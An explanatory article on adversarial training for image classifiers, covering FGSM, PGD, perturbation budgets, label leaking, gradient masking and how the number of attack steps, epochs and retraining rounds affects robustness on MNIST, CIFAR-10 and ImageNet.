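# Adversarial training with too few rounds: when it fails against adversarial and nonsense inputs

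## What are adversarial examples, nonsense inputs and training rounds?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered to make it err. An algorithm changes the training inputs so that the current model does badly on them, and the model then learns the correct answers for the changed versions. Such attacks are older than adversarial training, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces them back to attacks on simple spam filters in 2004 and earlier. NIST also notes that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make such inputs with gradients, one of them against the deep networks that classify images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then showed how to produce altered inputs quickly enough to use them throughout training. How much protection the method gives depends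 partly on how long and how hard the model trains, and "how long" can mean three different quantities.

Most of the evidence comes from image classification, and much of it from three public datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each a grid of 784 grey values. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, such as frog, truck and airplane, with 3,072 values per image. The most common version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

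### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and computes a probability for every class. Its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, determine how it turns pixels into probabilities. The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

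Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, so the training algorithm moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes an attack as a search for inputs that produce a high loss while the weights stay fixed.

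Suppose an image has only three pixels, with brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the gradient of the loss with respect to these pixels is (2, 0.1, −3). Brightening the first pixel by 0.03 then raises the loss by about 0.06, and darkening the third by 0.04 raises it by about 0.12. Similar changes to the middle pixel barely affect the loss. These estimates use the gradient at one point, and they usually become less accurate as the image moves away from it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack in the 2014 paper, computes the gradient once, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recomputes it at each.

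### Inputs with a correct label and inputs without one

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broad definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. They observe that most work at the time used the term more narrowly, for a restricted and often small change to an input that the model handles correctly. The narrower definition suits adversarial training better, because the method needs a correct label to train on. For example, a photograph of a pig with a faint pattern added still shows a pig, so the correct label is still "pig" even if the model now classifies it as "airliner".

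A nonsense input belongs to none of the classes a model can choose from. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced "fooling images" that look to people like television static or abstract patterns, but that networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues use the older term "rubbish class" for such inputs and describe how a good model should handle them. A network that must divide 100% among ten digits should give each digit close to 10%. If the model instead has a separate yes-or-no detector for each digit, every detector should give a value near zero. A designer can also add an extra output for rubbish, which lets the model reject the input.

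Failures on adversarial examples and nonsense inputs need different fixes. The model has to give the same answer when an input changes slightly, and it has to avoid giving a confident answer to nonsense. A model could do either without the other. For example, a model that answers "frog" with full confidence to a frog photograph, every slightly altered version of it, and pure noise would resist adversarial examples of that photograph but fail on nonsense inputs.

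### How large a change counts as small

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest alteration that the attacker may make. Its size is commonly measured in one of three ways. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of values changed, regardless of how much each one changed. The three-pixel image shows how these measures differ.

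| Change to the three pixels | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.03, 0, −0.04) | 0.04 | 0.050 | 2 |
| (+0.03, +0.03, −0.03) | 0.03 | 0.052 | 3 |

The upper change is larger when measured by L-infinity, but the lower change is larger when measured by L2 or L0. An L-infinity budget of 0.031 would allow only the lower change, and an L2 budget of 0.051 would allow only the upper one.

The difference between L-infinity and L2 distances grows when an image has thousands of pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that fixes two budgets for CIFAR-10: 8/255 in L-infinity (eight brightness levels out of 255, which some papers write as 8) and 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet it uses 4/255 in L-infinity. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a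 single value by 0.5 uses the whole L2 budget and is about sixteen times what the L-infinity budget permits. Each budget therefore allows images that the other forbids, and a model trained under one has not been trained on many of the images the other allows.

A budget can also be too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. No classifier can recover the original label from that square. At some point as the budget grows, an adversarial example becomes a nonsense input, and researchers choose ε well below that point.

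### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness. The attacker may want any error or one particular wrong answer. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see its answers. Defences are usually tested with white-box attacks, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

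Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defence is claimed to resist L2 changes up to 1.5, an attack of another type does not disprove the claim, though it may show that the claim had little practical value. The same applies when a model trained on small pixel changes fails on rotated images. It also applies when the model fails on noise, because nonsense falls under what Gilmer and colleagues call "unconstrained input", where the attacker may submit anything and does not have to stay close to a starting image.

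Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly when nobody has tampered with them. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share that it classifies correctly under every alteration that the threat model allows. Nobody can check every alteration for a network of realistic size, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed. For example, one MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against a PGD attack with 40 steps, but 89.3% against one with 100 steps and 20 random starting points. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the name of the attack, since a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

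For this reason the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks, and counts an image as robust only if it withstands all four. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results for the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255, where an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to eight levels. Their clean accuracy averages 87.49% and their robust accuracy 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy, so it still fails on about a quarter of the images under attack. It also gives up some ordinary accuracy, with 93.6% on clean images against 99.5% for the best model that had no adversarial training.

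### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as the same search with an opponent inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and S for the set of alterations δ within the budget. The expectation 𝔼 is an average over the data. The objective is to find the weights that minimise the average of the highest loss that any allowed alteration can cause for each input.

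The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed alteration that raises the loss most for one input and one fixed set of weights. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to make the loss low even in these worst cases. If training could make this worst-case loss low enough for every input, the model would resist every attack within the budget, not just one known attack.

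In practice nobody finds the worst alteration exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as only an approximation, whose quality depends partly on the strength of the training attack. Danskin's theorem lets the trainer find the worst alteration, treat it as fixed, and compute the weight update as if the altered image were ordinary data. But the theorem assumes a true maximum and a smooth loss, while real attacks find only good local maxima and the loss of common networks is not smooth everywhere. Mądry and colleagues report that the updates work anyway when the attack is PGD. With a weak attack, the same update lowers the loss on alterations that are not the dangerous ones.

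The formula also doesn't cover nonsense inputs, so any effect adversarial training has on them is a side effect. It averages over inputs that have a label y, and the inner search stays within ε of each. Random noise has no y and usually lies far outside every such neighbourhood. Goodfellow and colleagues tested MNIST models on Gaussian noise with 784 values. Such a sample nearly always includes values above 2, while a digit's pixels stop at 1, so the noise differs from any digit by more than 1 in L-infinity distance. Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 0.3 for training on MNIST.

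### Three counts that go by the name of rounds

NIST defines adversarial training as "iteratively generating and inserting adversarial examples with their correct labels at training time". The word "iteratively" leaves open what repeats. It could be any of three loops, one inside another:

```
repeat 3 times:                        attack-and-retrain rounds
    search the finished model for new failures; add them to the dataset
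    repeat 20 times:                   epochs
        for each batch of 100 images:
            repeat 10 times:           attack steps
                alter the images to raise the loss, within the budget
            update the weights once, on the altered images
```

An attack step is one gradient update of the input. An epoch is one training pass over the whole dataset. An attack-and-retrain round is a cycle in which someone attacks a trained model, collects the failures and retrains the model on them.

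Suppose the dataset holds 1,000 images after the first search. One epoch then has ten batches, with ten weight updates and 100 attack steps. Twenty epochs make 200 weight updates and 2,000 attack steps. Each image goes through 200 attack steps in total, ten per epoch, and each epoch's attack starts over against the current weights. An attack step takes roughly as much computation as a weight update, so this run takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training with the same number of epochs, which is the main reason people are tempted to use fewer attack steps.

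Published recipes use very different numbers of attack steps, epochs and outer cycles. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses 10 attack steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, for 110 epochs, with no outer cycle. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, evolved nonsense images that it labelled with confidence, put those images into an added eleventh class, and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. They ran 15 iterations of this cycle, adding 6,000 images in the first and 1,000 in each later one, and used no attack steps in the training inside each cycle. Describing either experiment as "many rounds" or "few rounds" is therefore useless without naming the loop.

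The loops also do different jobs, so too few rounds of one may cause different problems from too few of another. More attack steps bring the inner search closer to the true worst case. More epochs give the weights more time to adapt to what that search finds. Only the attack-and-retrain cycle can bring in failures that the inner search doesn't cover, such as nonsense images or a type of alteration outside the budget.

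Some methods make training rounds harder to count. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its models with "free" adversarial training, a shortcut that Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019. This method replays each batch K times, and each replay uses one gradient computation to update both the alteration (an attack step) and the weights (a training step). With K set to 8, ten nominal epochs process each image eighty times.

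## How does the procedure of Goodfellow and colleagues work?

Training on adversarial examples was possible before 2014, but it was too slow to be practical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had shown that a barely visible change to a photograph could make an image network give a wrong answer. Their attack picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. Because that problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum instead:

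$$c\,|r| + L(x+r,\, l)$$

Here r is the change, l is the wrong label, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. A large c gives a tiny change that may not fool the network, while a small c gives a change that fools it but may be larger than necessary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the procedure as two nested searches. The outer search tries different values of c. For each value, the inner search uses an optimiser called L-BFGS to adjust the image over many steps.

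Suppose the outer search tries ten values of c and each takes 50 gradient computations. Altering one image then takes 500 gradient computations, and altering all 60,000 MNIST training images once takes 30 million. The attack would have to run again as the weights change.

Szegedy and colleagues tried training on such examples anyway, using a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training data and continually replaced a random part of the pool. Test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. These are errors on ordinary images, so they don't show whether the network had become harder to attack. A year later, Szegedy and his colleague Goodfellow returned to the problem with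 Shlens, using an attack that needed much less computation.

### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because models behave too much like linear functions. This explanation led to the attack that needs less computation. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, scattered among ordinary images much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals, so finding one should take a careful search.

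A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, x the image and η (eta) the alteration, the new score is

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

The attacker wants to make the second term as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than ε. Each pixel contributes separately, so the attacker does best by changing every pixel by ε, brightening those with positive weights and darkening those with negative weights. In symbols, η = ε sign(w). Each pixel then adds ε times the absolute value of its weight. With n pixels and a mean absolute weight of m, the total shift is εmn.

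With a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and a budget of 0.25, each pixel of an MNIST image shifts the score by only 0.025 on average, but all 784 pixels together shift it by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. If the model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, the attack raises a score of −10 to 9.6, and the probability rises from about 0.005% to more than 99.99%.

Adding pixels increases the shift without using more of the budget. With the same weights and budget, the score would shift by 0.075 for a three-pixel image and by 76.8 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

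The directions of the changes matter just as much. Suppose every weight has size 0.1 and each pixel gets brighter or darker by 0.25 depending on a coin toss. Most of the contributions then cancel, and the typical shift is 0.025 × √784 = 0.7, which is 28 times smaller than the shift from the attack. A person would find the two altered images about equally noisy.

### The fast gradient sign method

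Many deep networks are built from linear pieces, although the networks as a whole are not linear. Rectified linear units, for example, output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Designers prefer such pieces because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore work on deep networks too.

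To carry the argument over, replace the loss near an image with its linear approximation:

$$J(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

J is the paper's symbol for the loss, and the other symbols are as before. The gradient with respect to the pixels now plays the part that w played in the linear model, and the same reasoning gives the best alteration within the budget:

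$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is FGSM. It needs one gradient computation, where the earlier attack might need hundreds.

The three-pixel image from the previous section had values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and a gradient of (2, 0.1, −3). With ε = 0.03, FGSM changes it to (0.53, 0.23, 0.77). The linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by 0.06 + 0.003 + 0.09 = 0.153. The middle pixel moves as far as the others, although it adds almost nothing to the loss, because the L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately. For the same reason, FGSM usually alters the whole image, including the background.

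The attack worked well on networks without a defence. At ε = 0.25, an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. At ε = 0.1, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images. In the paper's best-known example, the GoogLeNet network labelled an ImageNet photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 per value, too small to see, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

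Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the linear explanation more directly by moving one MNIST digit progressively farther along the FGSM direction and recording the network's score for each of the ten classes. The scores followed nearly straight lines with occasional bends, and the network's answers stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay only in rare pockets of the input space, the errors would have appeared and disappeared as ε changed.

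Researchers still disagree about how much linearity explains adversarial examples. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, in a simplified theoretical setting, trained networks have a similar approximate linearity and that it leads to adversarial examples. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, reject the linearity hypothesis, partly because a linear classifier can be much less vulnerable than the one in the 2014 paper. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation instead. They estimate that the images a standard network confidently assigns to one CIFAR-10 class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, so that almost any image lies close to every class.

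Adversarial training with FGSM can work without a full explanation of adversarial inputs, as long as the loss is roughly linear out to a distance of ε from each training image. This condition is easier to meet when ε is small. Mądry and colleagues found that the most damaging changes align less with the gradient as the allowed change grows. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, also raises doubts about large changes but notes that FGSM is still widely used.

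### One update of the weights

With a cheap attack available, Goodfellow and colleagues could put it inside the training objective:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta,x,y) = \alpha\,J(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,J\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM version with the same label y. They set α to 0.5, which weights the two equally. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. The min-max objective that Mądry and colleagues wrote three years later has no separate term for clean images.

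One update of the weights goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run the clean images through the network and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, keeping the weights fixed.
4. Add ε to every pixel whose gradient is positive and subtract ε from every pixel whose gradient is negative.
5. Run the altered images through the same network and compute the loss against the original labels.
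6. Average the two losses, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower the average.
7. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

Suppose the network gives the correct digit a probability of 90% on a clean image and 10% on the altered version. The two losses are about 0.11 and 2.3, so the average is about 1.2, and nearly all of it comes from the altered image. Later in training, the network might give the correct digit 90% on both, and the two images would then contribute equally to the average loss.

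The network has to process each image twice, once clean and once altered, so an update takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary one. The extra computation is small compared with the hundreds of gradient computations per image that L-BFGS might need.

The seventh step is essential. Each update changes the weights, which changes the gradient with respect to the pixels, so an alteration that fooled the network before the update may no longer fool it afterward. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore made new adversarial examples against the current weights at every update. Making the examples once and reusing them would train the network to withstand attacks on its earlier weights. The pool that Szegedy and colleagues used was a compromise, because it always contained some examples made against older weights.

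The procedure uses one attack step per example and many epochs, with no separate attack-and-retrain cycle. Each epoch's attack starts again from the clean image, so more epochs give the network more one-step attacks to learn from but don't make the attacks stronger.

The update also doesn't account for how changing the weights would change FGSM's alteration, because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother alterations, such as small rotations of the input towards the gradient, that let the training algorithm account for the attacker's reaction. These improved accuracy on clean images much less than FGSM did, perhaps because they were easier to resist.

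They also had to decide where in the network to apply the alteration. Szegedy and colleagues had seen improvements only when they also altered the outputs of hidden layers. In the newer networks, nothing limited the size of those outputs, and training made them so large that an alteration of fixed size hardly mattered. Altering the input usually worked better, because pixel values can't grow like this.

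### What happened on MNIST

The main experiment used a version of MNIST in which the network receives the 784 pixel values as a plain list, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The baseline was a maxout network, a design that Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues introduced in *Maxout Networks* (2013). Each unit computes several linear functions of its input and outputs the largest. Trained with dropout, this network misclassified 0.94% of the clean test images.

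Adversarial training lowered the clean error to 0.84%, which is ten fewer mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images. Chance alone could produce a difference of about that size. The result with a larger network is more convincing. Goodfellow and colleagues increased the number of units per layer from 240 to 1,600. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and its clean error rose to 1.14%. With adversarial training, four runs from different random starting points reached 0.77% and a fifth reached 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. At the time this was the best published result on this version of MNIST, though statistically no different from an earlier 0.79%.

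Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, suggest that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy because it discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training images. This helps when the dataset is small and overfitting is the main problem. On ImageNet, where networks still make many errors on the training images, they found that a related method lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%.

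Adversarial training affected robustness much more than clean error, reducing error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so a user could not have relied on low confidence to detect an attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained two more networks on randomly altered images and attacked them with FGSM as well, to test whether the network needed adversarial examples or whether any noise of the same size would have had the same effect.

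| Images used in training | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random change of exactly +ε or −ε to each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random change between −ε and +ε to each pixel | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Clean images and their FGSM versions | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training on random noise gave almost no protection. In the case with 86.2% error, the noise changed each pixel by exactly as much as FGSM would, so only the directions of the changes differed. The weak protection is expected from the linearity argument, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel. A network can therefore learn to handle thousands of noisy digits without being trained on any whose changes all push towards a wrong answer.

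Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether attacks made against one network would work on another. FGSM examples made against the original network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, and examples made against the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% error on the original. Adversarial training therefore protected the network against attacks made for another network as well as direct ones, at least when both used FGSM.

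Adversarial examples made with another network's gradients caused 19.6% error, while those made with the target network's own gradients caused 17.9%. This is a little suspicious, because an attacker who can compute the target's gradients should do at least as well as one who has to use another network's. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, cite this result as an early hint that adversarially trained models may remain open to attacks carried over from other models. It would also fit gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become a poor guide to its weaknesses. But the difference is only 1.7 percentage points and comes from a single experiment, so it is weak evidence on its own.

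Kurakin and colleagues later checked the 2014 network for another problem, which they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its alteration, so a network trained on FGSM examples might learn to identify the label from the pattern of changes instead of from the digit. They found leaking, but it affected at most 79 of the 10,000 test images, at ε = 0.3. That is far too few to explain a fall in error from 89.4% to 17.9%.

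### Choosing the number of epochs

The first network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained adversarially had 240 units per layer, and it still made mistakes on adversarial versions of its own training images. In response, they enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer and changed the rule for deciding when to stop training.

The usual method, early stopping, sets aside some training images as a validation set and ends training when the error on them stops improving. The original maxout experiments stopped after 100 epochs without a drop in validation error. This rule no longer worked well with adversarial training, because the error on clean validation images levelled off and then improved only very slowly, while the error on FGSM versions of the same images had not levelled off.

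The clean validation error had levelled off, so the old rule could have ended training at a more or less random epoch. Someone who watches only clean accuracy can easily stop too early in this situation, because the network is still learning to resist the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the adversarial validation error to choose the number of epochs, then trained again for that many epochs on all 60,000 images.

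The experiment doesn't show how much the longer training contributed, because the size of the network also changed. The paper doesn't report how many epochs the new rule selected, so it gives no number of epochs that others could treat as sufficient.

### Limits of the 2014 evidence

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to produce the adversarial examples for training, for choosing the number of epochs and for the final test, with ε = 0.25 for all the MNIST results. The network classified 82.1% of test images correctly under this one attack, so that figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. They did not try an attack with more steps. They also ran FGSM against undefended networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their adversarial training results are from MNIST.

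MNIST is also unusually easy to defend. Tramèr and colleagues point out that more than 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore removes nearly all of an alteration of up to 0.3. When they applied this rounding to a network without adversarial training, a multi-step attack caused at most 11.4% error. They knew of no equally simple trick for ImageNet photographs, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a defense will work on harder datasets.

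Later work has superseded the 2014 numbers. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no robustness to PGD, and they trained on PGD examples instead. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and Rice (2020) revived one-step training by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 45% robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255 after six minutes of training.

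## How many attack steps does each training example need?

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to apply one-step adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a standard image network, on batches of 32 images, half clean and half adversarial. They varied the budget ε at random from image to image, up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. Their attack was a variant of FGSM that takes a single step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it never uses the correct label.

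Against this single-step attack, with a budget of 4 levels, the adversarially trained network classified 74.0% of images correctly, compared with 27.2% for a network without adversarial training. Nearly all of this protection disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker take five smaller steps within the same budget, recomputing the gradient each time. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 7.5%, compared with 5.5% for the other network. With a budget of 16 levels and twenty steps, the figures were 1.5% and 0.7%.

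They also tried training on multi-step examples and gained nothing from it. They suspected that their networks were too small.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues avoided using the correct label to generate attacks because plain FGSM, which uses it, had made images easier to classify, the opposite of what an attack should do. A network trained and tested with FGSM classified 88.7% of the attacked images correctly at a budget of 8, but only 76.6% of the clean ones.

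They attribute it to label leaking, which affected the 2014 MNIST network only slightly. A linear model with two classes shows how FGSM can reveal the label. FGSM lowers the score of every image in the first class by subtracting one fixed pattern, ε sign(w), and raises the score of every image in the second class by adding it. Anyone who can detect whether the pattern was added or subtracted can tell the class without looking at the picture. Deep networks produce more varied patterns, but apparently not varied enough to hide the label.

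Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked when the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but misclassifies it after an attack that did not. The leaking disappeared with attacks that ignore the true label and with multi-step attacks, presumably because several steps give less predictable results. They advise testers to replace the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction.

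Label leaking can inflate a robustness score, but it can't explain the collapse under five steps, because that network was trained on examples made without the true label.

### How a network can weaken the attack it trains on

Tramèr and colleagues found a more general problem. One-step training lowers the loss on the examples that the one-step attack finds. That loss can fall because the network becomes robust, so that no allowed alteration causes a high loss. It can also fall because the loss surface bends sharply near each training image, so that the gradient there points in a direction that raises the loss little. They call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

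Suppose an image has a single pixel of brightness 0.50, and the attack can change it by up to 0.03. The loss is 0.10 at 0.50 and rises gently to 0.12 at 0.47. In the other direction, it dips slightly and then climbs to 3 at 0.53. Because the loss at 0.50 increases as the pixel gets darker, FGSM moves the pixel to 0.47, where the loss is only 0.12. This gives training almost nothing to correct, even though the loss is 3 at 0.53, which is also within the budget.

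Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this in the ImageNet network from Kurakin and colleagues. On a standard Inception v3, the one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, but on the adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the standard network's (0.17 against 0.10) but less useful for the attack. One-step examples made with them were also weaker against other networks, including undefended ones, so the trained network had not merely memorised how to resist a particular set of alterations.

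This is a case of gradient masking, in which attacks that follow the gradient fail even though input changes that fool the network still exist within the perturbation budget. The network looks robust when tested only with those attacks, but other kinds of attack can still find such changes.

One such way, used by Tramèr and colleagues, needs only one gradient step. It first moves each image a short random distance, to get away from the sharp bend, and then takes the gradient step with the rest of the budget. At a budget of 16 levels (out of 256, in their scaling), it raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random move caused only 58.3% error, so a random first step worked better against this network than a first step along the gradient.

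In those experiments, adding a random start to the one-step attack did not fix the training. An MNIST network trained with the new attack reached more than 90% accuracy against it but only 18.0% against a 20-step attack. Later one-step methods do much better, though networks trained with them can still suddenly lose their robustness partway through training.

### Borrowing examples from other networks

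The network can reach the degenerate minimum because its weights determine both its answers and the attack it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues addressed this problem with ensemble adversarial training, which attacks either the network in training or one of a few already trained networks with fixed weights, chosen at random for each batch. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, so those made for the fixed networks are still hard for the network in training, which cannot weaken them.

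Ensemble training helped against attacks similar to those used in training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, with examples made on three networks that were not used in training. The worst of these attacks caused 34.5% error after ordinary one-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training. Error on clean images was slightly higher with ensemble training, at 20.2% compared with 19.8%. The ensemble-trained network won the first round of a 2017 competition among 70 defences, in which attackers had no access to the networks.

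An attacker who knows the weights can still defeat ensemble adversarial training. Multi-step attacks made directly against the ensemble-trained networks caused about as much error as they did after ordinary one-step training. Training on examples borrowed from other models makes the network's gradients a better guide to which perturbations increase the loss, but those examples are still not close to the worst case.

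### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues put more work into the attack itself. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and repeats a small FGSM-like step:

$$x^{0} = x + u, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here u is a random alteration from the allowed set S, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside S to the nearest point in S. For an L-infinity budget, the projection moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

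If PGD attacks the earlier three-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02, it might start at the random point (0.51, 0.18, 0.81), where the gradient has signs (+, +, −). The first step then gives (0.53, 0.20, 0.79). The gradient there may have signs (+, −, −), because the loss is curved. In that case, the second step gives (0.55, 0.18, 0.77), and the projection returns the first pixel to 0.53. FGSM would have stopped after brightening the middle pixel, whereas the second PGD step darkens it again.

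An image has thousands of dimensions, and PGD might stop at any of many local peaks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find alterations with much higher loss than PGD does. The similar losses also mean that one run per image is enough during training, especially as the next epoch uses a new random start.

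On MNIST they trained with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. The resulting network reached 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under FGSM, and stayed near 90% under the strongest PGD attack they tried. On CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2 levels with a budget of 8:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

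Using more attack steps at test time still lowered accuracy, but accuracy did not collapse as it did on ImageNet. The network trained on seven-step attacks held up against twenty-step attacks.

A stronger training attack doesn't help a network that is too small to fit the examples. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD examples, some assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

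### Five steps or thirty

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained 152-layer networks on ImageNet with a budget of 16 levels. They varied the number of attack steps per training example and compared several ways of combining clean and adversarial images. One of these, logit pairing, penalizes the network for giving different raw scores to the clean and altered versions of an image. The table shows each network's accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack.

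| Attack steps in training | Adversarial images only | Clean and adversarial | Clean and adversarial, logit pairing | Clean and adversarial, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | about 0% | 0.3% | 31.2% |

Cutting the attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered robustness by 3.3 percentage points when the network trained only on adversarial images. When it trained on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images, as in the 2014 procedure, the same cut removed all of its robustness. Whether five steps are enough therefore depends on the training mixture, even with the same dataset and type of network.

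A weak test attack would have hidden most of the benefit of training with more steps. Under a 10-step attack, the logit-pairing network scored 47.3% after training with 10 steps and 48.8% after training with 30. Under a 2,000-step attack, it scored 3.3% and 23.0%, respectively.

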